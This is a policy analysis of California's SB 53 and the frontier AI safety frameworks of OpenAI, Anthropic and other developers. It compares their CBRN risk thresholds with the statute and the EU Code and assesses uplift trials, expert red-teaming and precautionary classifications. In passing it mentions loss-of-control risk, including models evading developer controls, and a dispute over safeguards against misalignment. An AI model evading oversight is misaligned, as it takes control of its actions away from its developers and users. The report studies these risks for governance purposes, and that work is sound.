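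The early record of the food rules shows how hard it is to evaluate plans. Three years after the rules for fish began, most processors' plans still did not comply. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, nearly all because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could only judge whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. An attorney general enforcing SB 53 could easily be limited in the same way.

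The rules may have worked anyway. After they were introduced, the prevalence of *Salmonella* in the department's samples fell by roughly 10–60%, depending on the product. There was no control group, so other changes could explain some of the fall. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that management-based approaches can produce good results, but that the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for these approaches to be the main form of protection.

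SB 53 does not require any agency to approve a framework before a developer uses it. Coglianese and Lazer thought early government involvement was most useful where the criteria for a good plan are unclear, as they are here. They also warned that approving plans in advance becomes too expensive when there are many sites, and one of the chemical safety rules they studied covered more than 25,000 facilities. Few companies train frontier models and have enough revenue to count as large developers, so the volume of work is a poor reason for California not to review their frameworks, and a lack of expert staff would be a better one.

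### Flexible rules and weak standards

Supporters of SB 53 think its flexibility is necessary. When he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom wrote that "adaptability is critical" and that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The Assembly committee cited a projection that training some models would take about 100 times as much computing power in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. A test that separated safe models from dangerous ones at the start of that period might be useless by the end, and could even do harm if companies that passed the official test felt less need to run a better one.

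Publicity might also improve weak thresholds. The state's expert working group argued that companies have a stronger incentive to follow best practice when they disclose their safety measures and others verify them, because outsiders can see who falls short. The company with the nine-in-ten threshold would have to defend it to journalists, customers and its own staff. But the working group's argument depended on verification as well as disclosure. The committee made the same point, comparing unaudited developers to students grading their own exams.

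The independent audits that the Legislature dropped would have made it harder for developers to rely on vague promises. The auditors would have checked whether a developer had followed its protocol and identified any part that was too unclear to check. A developer could still have chosen an undemanding threshold, but the auditors would have flagged as unclear the promise of the company that committed only to "appropriate" tests.

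ARI's most serious objection is that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a risk, even if the company finds that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk. This is right unless the company's own framework promises a response. ARI adds that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The company must also publish a justification, but SB 53 sets no standard that the justification must meet.

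In November 2025, ARI argued against using SB 53 as the model for a federal law and preferred New York's original RAISE Act. That version required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable risks. New York has since dropped those rules.

The worry that rules will become outdated is a good argument against writing test scores into a statute, but a much weaker one against requiring reasonable safeguards, because what counts as reasonable can change with the technology. A court in 2030 would ask what a careful developer should do in 2030. But companies would not know in advance exactly what such a rule required, and judges with little technical knowledge might misjudge what is reasonable. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone outside the companies is competent to decide when a threshold is too weak. ARI thinks federal agencies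 could do it, starting from the best of the companies' own practices.

### Risk tiers in the EU Code

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice also lets developers choose their own measures, but it requires them to justify the choice. A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" for CBRN and the other risks that the Code specifies. The tiers must be defined by what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

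The company must also set acceptance criteria for deciding from the tiers whether a risk is acceptable. It must justify these criteria and leave a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the limits of its tests. If the risk is not acceptable, the company commits not to go ahead with developing or releasing the model until it has reduced the risk. SB 53 does not require this commitment or a justification of the original threshold.

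The nine-in-ten threshold would meet some of the Code's conditions, since it is measurable and the model hasn't reached it. But the company would have to explain to the AI Office why it is acceptable for 40% of untrained people to succeed, which would be difficult. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and it receives an unredacted copy of the framework.

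Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand information, evaluate models, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

The Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so European officials would have no set limit to cite in arguing that 40% is too high. They could still reject the company's justification as inadequate, whereas California's attorney general would first have to show that SB 53 required the company to justify its threshold.

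## Which definition the developers' compliance documents use

Anthropic published its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53's framework requirement took effect. It was the first major AI company to describe how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published an equivalent document in May 2026. Both companies wrote new documents for the law and kept their voluntary policies.

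In their compliance documents, the companies had to connect the legal definition of harm to a threshold they could test. OpenAI took its harm figure from California, its description of weapons risk from the European Union and its thresholds from its own Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has changed the thresholds in its compliance documents whenever it has changed its voluntary policy in the same area.

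### OpenAI's framework and its three sources

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the safety framework that the EU Code of Practice requires. OpenAI uses the European term "systemic risk" for both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks.

| Part of the document | OpenAI's wording | Source | Main difference from the source |
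|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "Greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in property damage or losses, from a single incident | SB 53 | Serious injuries are missing |
| CBRN risk | Enabling "attacks or accidents", for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" | EU Code | Almost none |
| Tier 1 | "Minimal advantage" over public information, "minor uplift", or lower barriers for experts | No counterpart in the Preparedness Framework's two levels | New lowest level |
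| Tier 2 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Preparedness Framework, High | Adds examples |
| Tier 3 | Enabling an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or making a biological threat without human intervention | Preparedness Framework, Critical | Adds examples |

OpenAI's sentence on scale follows SB 53 closely, including the phrases "foreseeable and material" and "arising from a single incident". But OpenAI counts only deaths, while the statute counts deaths and serious injuries together. The California Assembly committee's synopsis of the bill also omits serious injuries. Read alone, OpenAI's figure would exclude a chemical attack that seriously injured 60 people but killed nobody, which the statute includes.

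This omission probably has little legal effect. OpenAI introduces the figure with the word "including", so the sentence doesn't list every harm covered. OpenAI also promises to manage catastrophic risks "as defined under the TFAIA" (the abbreviation of SB 53's formal title), and a court would probably apply that definition. The omission could matter more inside the company if staff use the shorter sentence to decide which attacks to study.

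For CBRN weapons, OpenAI used the European text instead of SB 53's weapons clause, and the phrase "expert-level assistance" does not appear in its document. OpenAI did borrow from the rest of SB 53's list. Its loss-of-control category includes evading the controls of a developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, makes the same choice. The August version drew mainly on the EU Code. In November METR added SB 53 as a source and aimed to satisfy both, but warned that the template might not fully comply. The November version kept the August definition of CBRN risk, which OpenAI's definition matches almost word for word.

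A company that has to satisfy both sets of rules may prefer the European wording because it is broader. It covers accidents as well as attacks, and designing, acquiring, distributing and using weapons or materials as well as creating and releasing them. By assessing all of this, the company would cover most of the American clause without having to decide what "expert-level" means.

One of OpenAI's examples resembles the missing phrase. It describes a Tier 2 model as giving information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts" that a non-specialist would struggle to find. The better reading of the California clause also describes a non-expert getting help as good as an expert's. But this is only an example, and a model reaches Tier 2 only if it enables novices to succeed.

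### What the copied thresholds leave out

Tier 2 and Tier 3 repeat the High and Critical levels almost exactly, including High's comparison with the tools of 2021. SB 53 requires developers to describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore met this requirement with thresholds it had written five months before the bill became law, for a policy concerned with thousands of deaths.

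OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" from its compliance document because it wants the framework to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect its evolving practices. The two documents define harm very differently, but their biological and chemical thresholds are nearly the same. OpenAI uses the same test to look for a risk of 51 deaths under one document and thousands of deaths under the other.

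Using one test for both is reasonable if a model that enables novices to make weapons could cause either disaster. It works less well for models that could contribute to a smaller attack without meeting the novice test. For example, Tier 1 includes models that lower barriers for experts, so a model that saves specialists months of work on a known weapon fits there. Tier 1 also includes a model that offers little more than a search engine. Under the state definition, the first model might contribute materially to a catastrophe, while the second probably would not.

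OpenAI's CBRN category includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but Tier 2 covers only biological and chemical threats, and the specific cases in Tier 3 are biological. OpenAI promises to keep developing threat models for nuclear and radiological weapons and to consult national security bodies. Its practical reasons for not testing further mostly concern nuclear weapons, and it doesn't separately explain why it has no radiological threshold.

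None of OpenAI's CBRN tiers specifies how many novices must succeed or how much better they must do, although the company describes the tiers as a system that "quantifies" capability. Before deployment, OpenAI compares a model's test scores with levels it set in advance but does not publish in the document. It then considers other evidence, such as testing by outside experts, and makes a "holistic judgment". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of experts grade AI companies, recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable.

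SB 53's definition also includes risk from a developer's storage and internal use of a model, which OpenAI's assessment process covers only in part. OpenAI applies the process to models it has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" for risks from circumventing oversight. The process might not cover an employee who used an unreleased model to get help with a weapon. OpenAI has other protections against this, including staff screening, access limits and monitoring, but these are security controls and do not measure the weapons risk.

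OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level, unless further measures reduce that risk sufficiently. The EU Code, unlike SB 53, calls for such a promise. But because OpenAI uses one document for both, California's attorney general may be able to enforce the promise. The attorney general would still have to deal with the fact that OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable.

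### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets capability tiers for cyberattacks, for all four kinds of CBRN weapon, and for sabotage and loss of control. When Anthropic published the document, it wrote that much of the content "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years". The revision history supports this for chemical and biological weapons.

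*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers and compares successive versions from seven of them. It also reproduces the changelog of Anthropic's legal document, which the table shows beside the changes in the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Compliance framework | Change to its weapons tiers | Voluntary policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, 19 December 2025 | First version | Version 2.2, with the CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 thresholds |
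| Version 1.1, 2 March 2026 | Anthropic revised the tiers in every category | Version 3.0 had taken effect six days earlier |
| Version 1.2, 8 June 2026 | Anthropic revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic had revised CB-2 in May |
| Version 2, 24 July 2026 | None listed; Anthropic revised the threshold for automated AI research | Version 3.4 had taken effect on 8 July |

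The June entry is the clearest link. It concerns "novel chemical/biological weapons production", which is the subject of CB-2, and Anthropic said in both documents that it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". The legal threshold for novel weapons is therefore very probably CB-2 or something close to it. The lower tier probably also follows CB-1, since the March revision came so soon after Anthropic rewrote the whole voluntary policy, but the changelog does not confirm this.

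If the legal tier means the same as CB-2, it covers disasters at least as large as COVID-19, which is far more harm than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic would then rely on the lower tier to identify most models that could pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

Anthropic's compliance framework covers more types of weapons than its voluntary policy. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the framework assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, while the voluntary policy's weapons thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons. It had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the voluntary policy that February, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, so the law may be the reason Anthropic still publicly commits to assessing them.

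The changelog shows that Anthropic revised the legal threshold for new weapons, but not whether the threshold became easier or harder to cross. Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier texts from the website that hosts the document, so readers cannot compare the versions. SB 53 requires a developer to publish the modified framework and a justification, but "to better track the threat model of concern" could justify a change in either direction.

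### Amended policies at other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft revised their policies in 2026. The dates and some of the changes suggest that they wrote with the new rules in mind, though each company could have a separate document as its SB 53 framework. The Future of Life Institute also reported that several companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

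The policy names in the table come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The changes come from Zhu, who counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. The counts include new commitments.

| Developer | Existing policy | Revision around the start of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1 in 2026, with 27 material changes |
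| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Version 2 in 2026, with 81 material changes, 57 of them new commitments |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | A February 2026 version, with 21 material changes |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Versions of 30 December 2025 and 30 June 2026, with 9 and 44 material changes |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | No second version by September 2026 |

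Microsoft's revision is the most explicit about the law. The company had promised to discuss possible improvements to its policy every six months, and it now promises to do so at least every twelve months. In its changelog, Microsoft describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires an annual review, so Microsoft replaced a stricter voluntary promise with one that matches the legal minimum. This complicates Anthropic's argument that a legal duty would protect existing practices, because a minimum below a company's current practice can also make it easier for the company to do less.

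Under its earlier policy, Meta would not release a model that reached its High level, meaning one that would significantly help someone bring about a catastrophic outcome. Meta can now release such a model if mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower and it has strong evidence that they withstand attack. This change probably brings Meta closer to OpenAI, which also allows the release of a High model with sufficient safeguards. It also brings Meta's policy closer to SB 53, which puts assessment before mitigation.

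xAI seems to have adapted its old policy just in time. Zhu's files label the December 2025 version "faif", which probably stands for "frontier AI framework", the term in the statute. That version made few changes. The June 2026 version made many more, and some of its new language resembles the EU Code. For instance, xAI had promised to keep a model's dishonesty rate below one in two on a particular test, and it replaced this with a general "systemic risk acceptance criteria". The old figure was undemanding, but outsiders could at least check it.

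Zhu found no public explanation from xAI for either revision. If the June changes were a "material modification" under SB 53, xAI had 30 days to publish a justification. The Future of Life Institute made a more basic criticism, that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its criticism concerns the earlier version.

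Zhu's study includes only one version of Amazon's policy, which predates SB 53. The law does not require a new document if an existing one covers the ten required topics. A policy written before the law is unlikely to cover them all, so Amazon would probably need to add something if it has trained a model large enough to fall under the law.

METR compared the companies' weapons thresholds in December 2025, before these revisions, so some of the wording in its comparison may be out of date. If Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft still rely on thresholds without a casualty figure, they have the same problem as OpenAI in applying them to SB 53.

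### Why Anthropic and OpenAI keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI could have amended their existing policies too. They may have chosen not to because they wanted freedom to go beyond the law or depart from it in other ways. They may also have wanted to limit their legal liability for voluntary promises.

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of what best practices should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". OpenAI writes that it will continue to use its Preparedness Framework to manage the most serious risks, including where its practices "go beyond current legal requirements".

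OpenAI's voluntary policy does not depend on how much computing power went into a model, so it can cover models below SB 53's 10^26 threshold. It also has a rule for halting development at Critical, whereas the legal document has no equally explicit rule for Tier 3. Anthropic uses its voluntary policy to recommend standards for the whole industry, which would make little sense in a document about its own compliance.

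But Anthropic's words "otherwise differs" are at least as important as "goes beyond". On weapons harm, both voluntary policies are narrower than the law in some respects. Anthropic's leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's addresses much larger disasters than the statute does. A company that only wanted to exceed the law could put the legal minimum and its additional commitments in one document. Two documents are more useful if it also wants to leave some legally required subjects out of its voluntary policy.

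The second explanation depends on SB 53's penalties, which apply when a developer breaks a promise in its compliance framework but probably not when it breaks one in a separate voluntary policy. If a developer combined the two in a single document, the attorney general could enforce every promise in it.

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have a clear incentive to keep ambitious or uncertain promises out of the legal document. Neither company mentions liability in these explanations of the split, so we can only infer that it was a motive. The legal effect is much better supported, because it follows from the statute's wording whatever the companies intended.

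One of Anthropic's security commitments lost most of its detail when it became legally enforceable. In its 2025 voluntary policy, Anthropic called for plans to audit its security programme and expected these to include sampling of controls and periodic tests by renowned outside experts. Zhu traced this commitment to a passage in the compliance framework where Anthropic writes that it has its controls "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Legal caution might well explain the change, since a general promise is harder to break, but so might summarising several policies in one document.

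Other evidence fits the liability explanation less well. Anthropic supported SB 53 and proposed a federal law that would make it illegal for a company to lie about following its framework. OpenAI put a promise not to deploy models with unacceptable risk into the document that the attorney general can enforce. These choices make it unlikely that avoiding liability was the only aim, though legal caution may still have been a motive.

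Zhu's counts provide a rough test of whether fear of penalties was the main reason companies weakened their promises. If it were, companies that use one document for both purposes should have weakened theirs the most, because the attorney general can enforce everything in it. Leaving aside new commitments, Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 of the 60 commitments it materially changed in its February 2026 voluntary policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft together did so for 26 of 53 in their 2026 revisions.

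This is the opposite of what the liability explanation predicts, but the evidence is thin. It covers four revisions and assumes that the other three companies have no separate compliance document. Zhu also used language models for much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic had another reason to loosen its policy, since it no longer wanted to make certain commitments unless its competitors did too. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, argued that honesty about these limits was better than keeping commitments a company would not follow. It also warned that other companies might use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

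The split between the compliance framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy weakens one of Anthropic's arguments for SB 53, whatever the reason for the split. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". However, the law applies to the compliance framework, and most of the commitments Anthropic had developed since 2023 were in the policy. Two months later, Anthropic removed or weakened many of them. It announced the rewrite and explained its main reasons, but Zhu found that the announcement gave no indication of 27 of the 86 material changes.

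OpenAI's two documents are harder to separate than Anthropic's, as Anthropic describes them. OpenAI writes that its documents "together describe" its practices, and the legal document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment. If OpenAI broke a rule in that appendix, the attorney general could argue that the rule was part of the statutory framework. OpenAI could reply that referring readers to a voluntary policy for more detail does not turn it into a legal one.

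In a February 2026 dispute, the watchdog group The Midas Project claimed in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. The model was rated High in cybersecurity, and the safeguards concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. A similar complaint about biological capability would now have to identify which of OpenAI's documents contained the promise. That could be an obstacle, because Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement of SB 53 to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

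## Whether capability tests can answer the legal question

A developer has to test its model to know whether its promise about weapons applies, whichever document contains that promise. The tests measure what the model can do, or how well people using it perform on a harmless substitute for weapons work. The state definition concerns the chance of a disaster, and working out that chance from a test score requires several estimates that the tests do not provide.

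### From a score to a risk

In automated tests, the cheapest kind, the model answers questions or works through a long task, and the developer compares its score with a fixed cut-off or with human experts' scores. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from the model and then rate what it gave them. Uplift trials, which compare people with and without the model, come closest to what CB-1 and High describe, but they are slow and expensive.

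High scores on knowledge tests are a poor guide to whether a model has crossed a threshold. On one multiple-choice virology test, human experts average 22%, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored about 40%. Yet Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described Sonnet 3.7 as "sufficiently far below" CBRN-3 to need only the company's basic safeguards. Anthropic thus judged that the model would be of little help to a novice seeking a weapon, even though it outscored virologists on the test.

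Even a perfect uplift trial would supply only one of the numbers that a risk estimate needs. A simple estimate of the extra attacks per year multiplies four of them:

- the number of people who seriously try to use the model for a weapon each year
- the share of those people who get past the safeguards
- the increase in each person's chance of success because of the model
- the chance that a successful attack is big enough to meet the legal definition

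Suppose 20 people a year try, 5% of them get past the safeguards, the model raises their chance of success by 2 percentage points, and 30% of successful attacks are big enough. The result is 0.006 extra attacks a year, or about one every 170 years. But these four numbers are guesses, and each could easily be too low by a factor of three. If all four were, the result would be about one attack every two years.

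An uplift trial helps estimate the chance of success, and attempts to break the safeguards help estimate how many people get past them. The other two numbers have to come from intelligence work and history. History provides little evidence, because terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons have been rare and, as Anthropic notes, have caused limited casualties.

Anthropic admits that it struggles with this step. In February it had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Claude Opus 4 and its more advanced models, although they had done well on its tests. It was unsure how skilled attackers would be. Experts also disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing laboratory work. The company can also test only stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. These stand-ins take a few days at most, while a real project could last months.

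### Anthropic's planning trial of 2025

The best-known uplift trial that a developer has used to classify a model is Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, while another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

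| | Average score | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 25% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42%, plus or minus 11 points | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63%, plus or minus 13 points | 2.53 times |
| Anthropic's cut-off for ASL-3 | | 2.8 times |

Opus 4 fell below the cut-off, which corresponds to a score of 70%. But if the margin of 13 points describes uncertainty about the average, the true average could be between 50% and 76%, or 2.0 to 3.0 times the control group's. In that case, the trial could not show whether Opus 4 was above or below the cut-off.

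The scores also measure the quality of a plan, not the chance that it would work. Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of two and a half, but every participant's plan still contained critical failures. If those failures meant that a plan would not work as written, nobody in either group produced a usable one.

This is decent evidence that Opus 4 "significantly" helped people, as CBRN-3 required and CB-1 still does. It is weaker evidence that the model reached OpenAI's High level, which requires a model to enable novices to create a threat, because a plan with a critical failure does not enable them to do so. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the model separately over three days, reported errors that would stop "many actors" from succeeding, though some might notice the errors and correct them.

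Under the state definition, help with a flawed plan could still contribute materially to an attack if someone later fixed the flaws. The trial's baseline fits SB 53 fairly well, since the control group could use the public internet. However, Anthropic says only that this group could not use Anthropic's models. If some of the group used another company's chatbot, the trial understated the uplift over SB 53's baseline, which excludes all foundation models.

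Anthropic was still relying on this trial in February 2026, when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. It saves these trials for its less capable models, where the result could decide between lighter and stronger safeguards. That is a sensible use of money under its own policy, since its most capable models get the stronger safeguards anyway. But it leaves Anthropic with the oldest evidence of this kind for the models most likely to pose a catastrophic risk.

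### The laboratory trial of novices

Making a weapon takes physical work as well as a good plan, so the next test is whether novices can do that work. The most direct evidence comes from a February 2026 study by Hong and colleagues, which randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either mid-2025 AI models or the internet only. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those without.

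These percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, a difference of one person. The result gives no sign that the models helped novices finish, but it can't rule out a large effect. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 640 people, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate.

The researchers pooled the results from the separate tasks and estimated that people with the models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could have somewhat reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them. Because the analysis was post hoc, the estimate is better treated as a reason to run a larger trial than as a finding.

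The trial counts against mid-2025 models having reached High, because very few novices completed the work and the models didn't visibly increase that number. It is less informative about the state definition. A doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% on real weapons work could well be a material contribution, but the trial was probably unable to detect an increase of that size. It also included no trained scientists, whom the state definition covers.

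Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, object to safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They warn that such assessments, together with inadequate benchmarks, could create a false sense of security.

One man's success shows that the barrier does not stop everyone, but we can't tell how often it stops people without knowing how many others tried and failed. His case also involved an explosive, not a living organism. Still, the laboratory results support part of the argument, because about five people completed the tasks using only the internet. A few novices can apparently acquire the skill without an AI model. That makes them more worrying as possible attackers, but it also means a model would add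 less to what they could do.

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models is known. Newer models are much more capable in general, so the 2025 result is weak evidence that they would fail to help. Their higher test scores do not prove that they would help either, because such scores were a poor predictor of Anthropic's judgement of Sonnet 3.7.

### Expert ratings and practical tasks in 2026

Anthropic's red-teaming of Claude Mythos 5.1 produced the closest thing to a direct measurement of "expert-level assistance". Specialists tested a version of the model without its usual refusals and rated its uplift from 0 to 4. Level 3 is "expert-level, operationally specific guidance", comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Level 4 is help from a world-leading expert.

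Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third expert gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The biology experts' median score was 2, meaning the model's help saves an expert meaningful time. No expert gave it a 4. The experts also considered the scenarios they had developed with the model largely feasible, though their own guidance had contributed to those scenarios.

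The state definition is better read as requiring help as good as an expert's. On that reading, two of the three chemists' ratings suggest that Mythos 5.1 sometimes qualifies. But the three disagree too much for their ratings to be a reliable test, and an assessor who relied only on the third chemist would have reached the opposite conclusion.

For CB-2, Anthropic used the same exercise to judge whether Mythos 5.1 could replace a scarce specialist. It concluded that the model could not, because it offered few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch. Those errors also matter for CB-1, because users who didn't know how to challenge the model tended to carry its mistakes forward, while those who did tended to catch them. The model may therefore be more useful to a trained scientist than to a novice. If so, the state definition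 would cover part of the model's danger that CB-1 does not.

Anthropic also commissioned a tabletop exercise in which five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an AI expert, planned a defence against a hypothetical crop disease in 16 hours. Two of the five teams included a relevant specialist. Those two teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

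These results suggest that the model helped general biologists do a specialist's planning. But no team worked without the model, so nobody knows how well the biologists would have done without it, and people can easily misjudge how well they would have done on their own. The participants were also far better trained than the people CB-1 describes.

Anthropic calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging models of Mythos 5.1's class. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic plans to retire another test because it is increasingly concerned that the scores don't reflect whether the model's answers would work in practice.

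Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, illustrates the problem. Opus 5 matched or slightly exceeded the earlier Mythos 5 on automated tests. Anthropic then gave both models a harmless 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 and another delivered none, because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work.

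Anthropic used these runs to support its judgement that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 and did not cross CB-2. But there were only three runs, and the weakness might disappear with a better prompt or a small update. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review by MCNAIR, urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and run more tests with people. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had added no automated CB-2 tests since May.

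### Precautionary classifications

The tests seldom settle whether a model has crossed a lower threshold, so Anthropic and OpenAI have often assumed as a precaution that it has and classified it accordingly. The table quotes the companies' statements of their doubts.

| Date | Model | Classification | How the company worded its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards, with no finding that it had crossed CBRN-3 | Anthropic "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" |
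| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and others with ASL-3 safeguards | Possibly at the threshold for known weapons | Anthropic wrote that they "potentially do meet" it, with "high uncertainty" |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 | Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1 |
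| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 | Anthropic concluded that its capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold" |

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same classification as Opus 5. OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High as a precaution in August 2025, and did the same in biology for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Its Critical rating for Astra applies only to cybersecurity.

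In May 2025 Anthropic said it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might return it to the basic safeguards if it found that ASL-3 was unnecessary. It has since kept the ASL-3 safeguards on Opus 4's more capable successors without settling whether they are necessary. Anthropic explains that once the safeguards are in place, "precisely determining whether the threshold has been crossed is less consequential".

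This lets the company do much less testing. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 5, without expert red-teaming, an uplift trial or a dedicated chemical weapons exercise, reasoning that the model did not push the frontier beyond Mythos 5. More testing might not have changed anything under the company's policy, but it could have helped determine how large a risk the safeguards have to reduce under SB 53.

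In June 2026, Anthropic described the help that Claude Sonnet 5 would give to people who otherwise couldn't develop these weapons as "limited", again noting uncertainty. That is a more definite judgement than "cannot rule out", but a court might still consider limited help a material contribution.

### The legal assessment in the 2026 reports

SB 53 lets a developer include its transparency report in a system card. A reader who looks there for Anthropic's assessment of catastrophic risk would find it expressed mostly in terms of CB-1 and CB-2.

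In the July card for Opus 5, Anthropic defined both thresholds as levels "under our RSP", its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. By September, the wording for Mythos 5.1 was "under our RSP and FCF", which added its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic also concluded that the model did not cross CB-2 or "the corresponding tier" in that framework. This confirms that the lower legal tier, like the higher one, uses the same test as the voluntary policy, so a single capability finding now applies to both documents.

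The conclusions about risk are harder to match to the law. In February, Anthropic rated its contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The July and September cards both describe this risk as low but not negligible. Anthropic gives no probability for any of these ratings, and in a footnote to the February report it again said it was not using SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk".

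The difference in meaning matters especially for chemical weapons. Anthropic wrote in February that chemical attacks would probably have to consist of many smaller attacks to reach catastrophic levels, which would give people a chance to detect them. That is a good reason to prioritize biological weapons if the worry is something like a pandemic. But even one of those smaller attacks could meet the state definition, so a "very low" rating that partly depends on this argument does not show that the risk of such an attack is low.

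The July card has no section on radiological or nuclear tests either, although the compliance framework covers both. Anthropic may assess those risks elsewhere.

CB-2's new wording widens the gap further because a model must now replace a scarce expert, not just "significantly help" attackers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Significant uplift is close to the statute's "materially contribute", so a model could fall short of CB-2 and still pose a catastrophic risk under the law.

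### Whether "cannot rule out" concedes a catastrophic risk

A state lawyer could read a precautionary classification as an admission. The statute requires a "foreseeable and material risk", and a company that writes that its model might help novices make biological weapons has foreseen the danger. Anthropic later explained its decision on Opus 4 by saying it "could no longer confidently rule out" that its most advanced model could help people with basic STEM backgrounds who tried to develop such weapons. In May 2025 it had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for certain safeguards, which sounds less like a factual claim about the danger.

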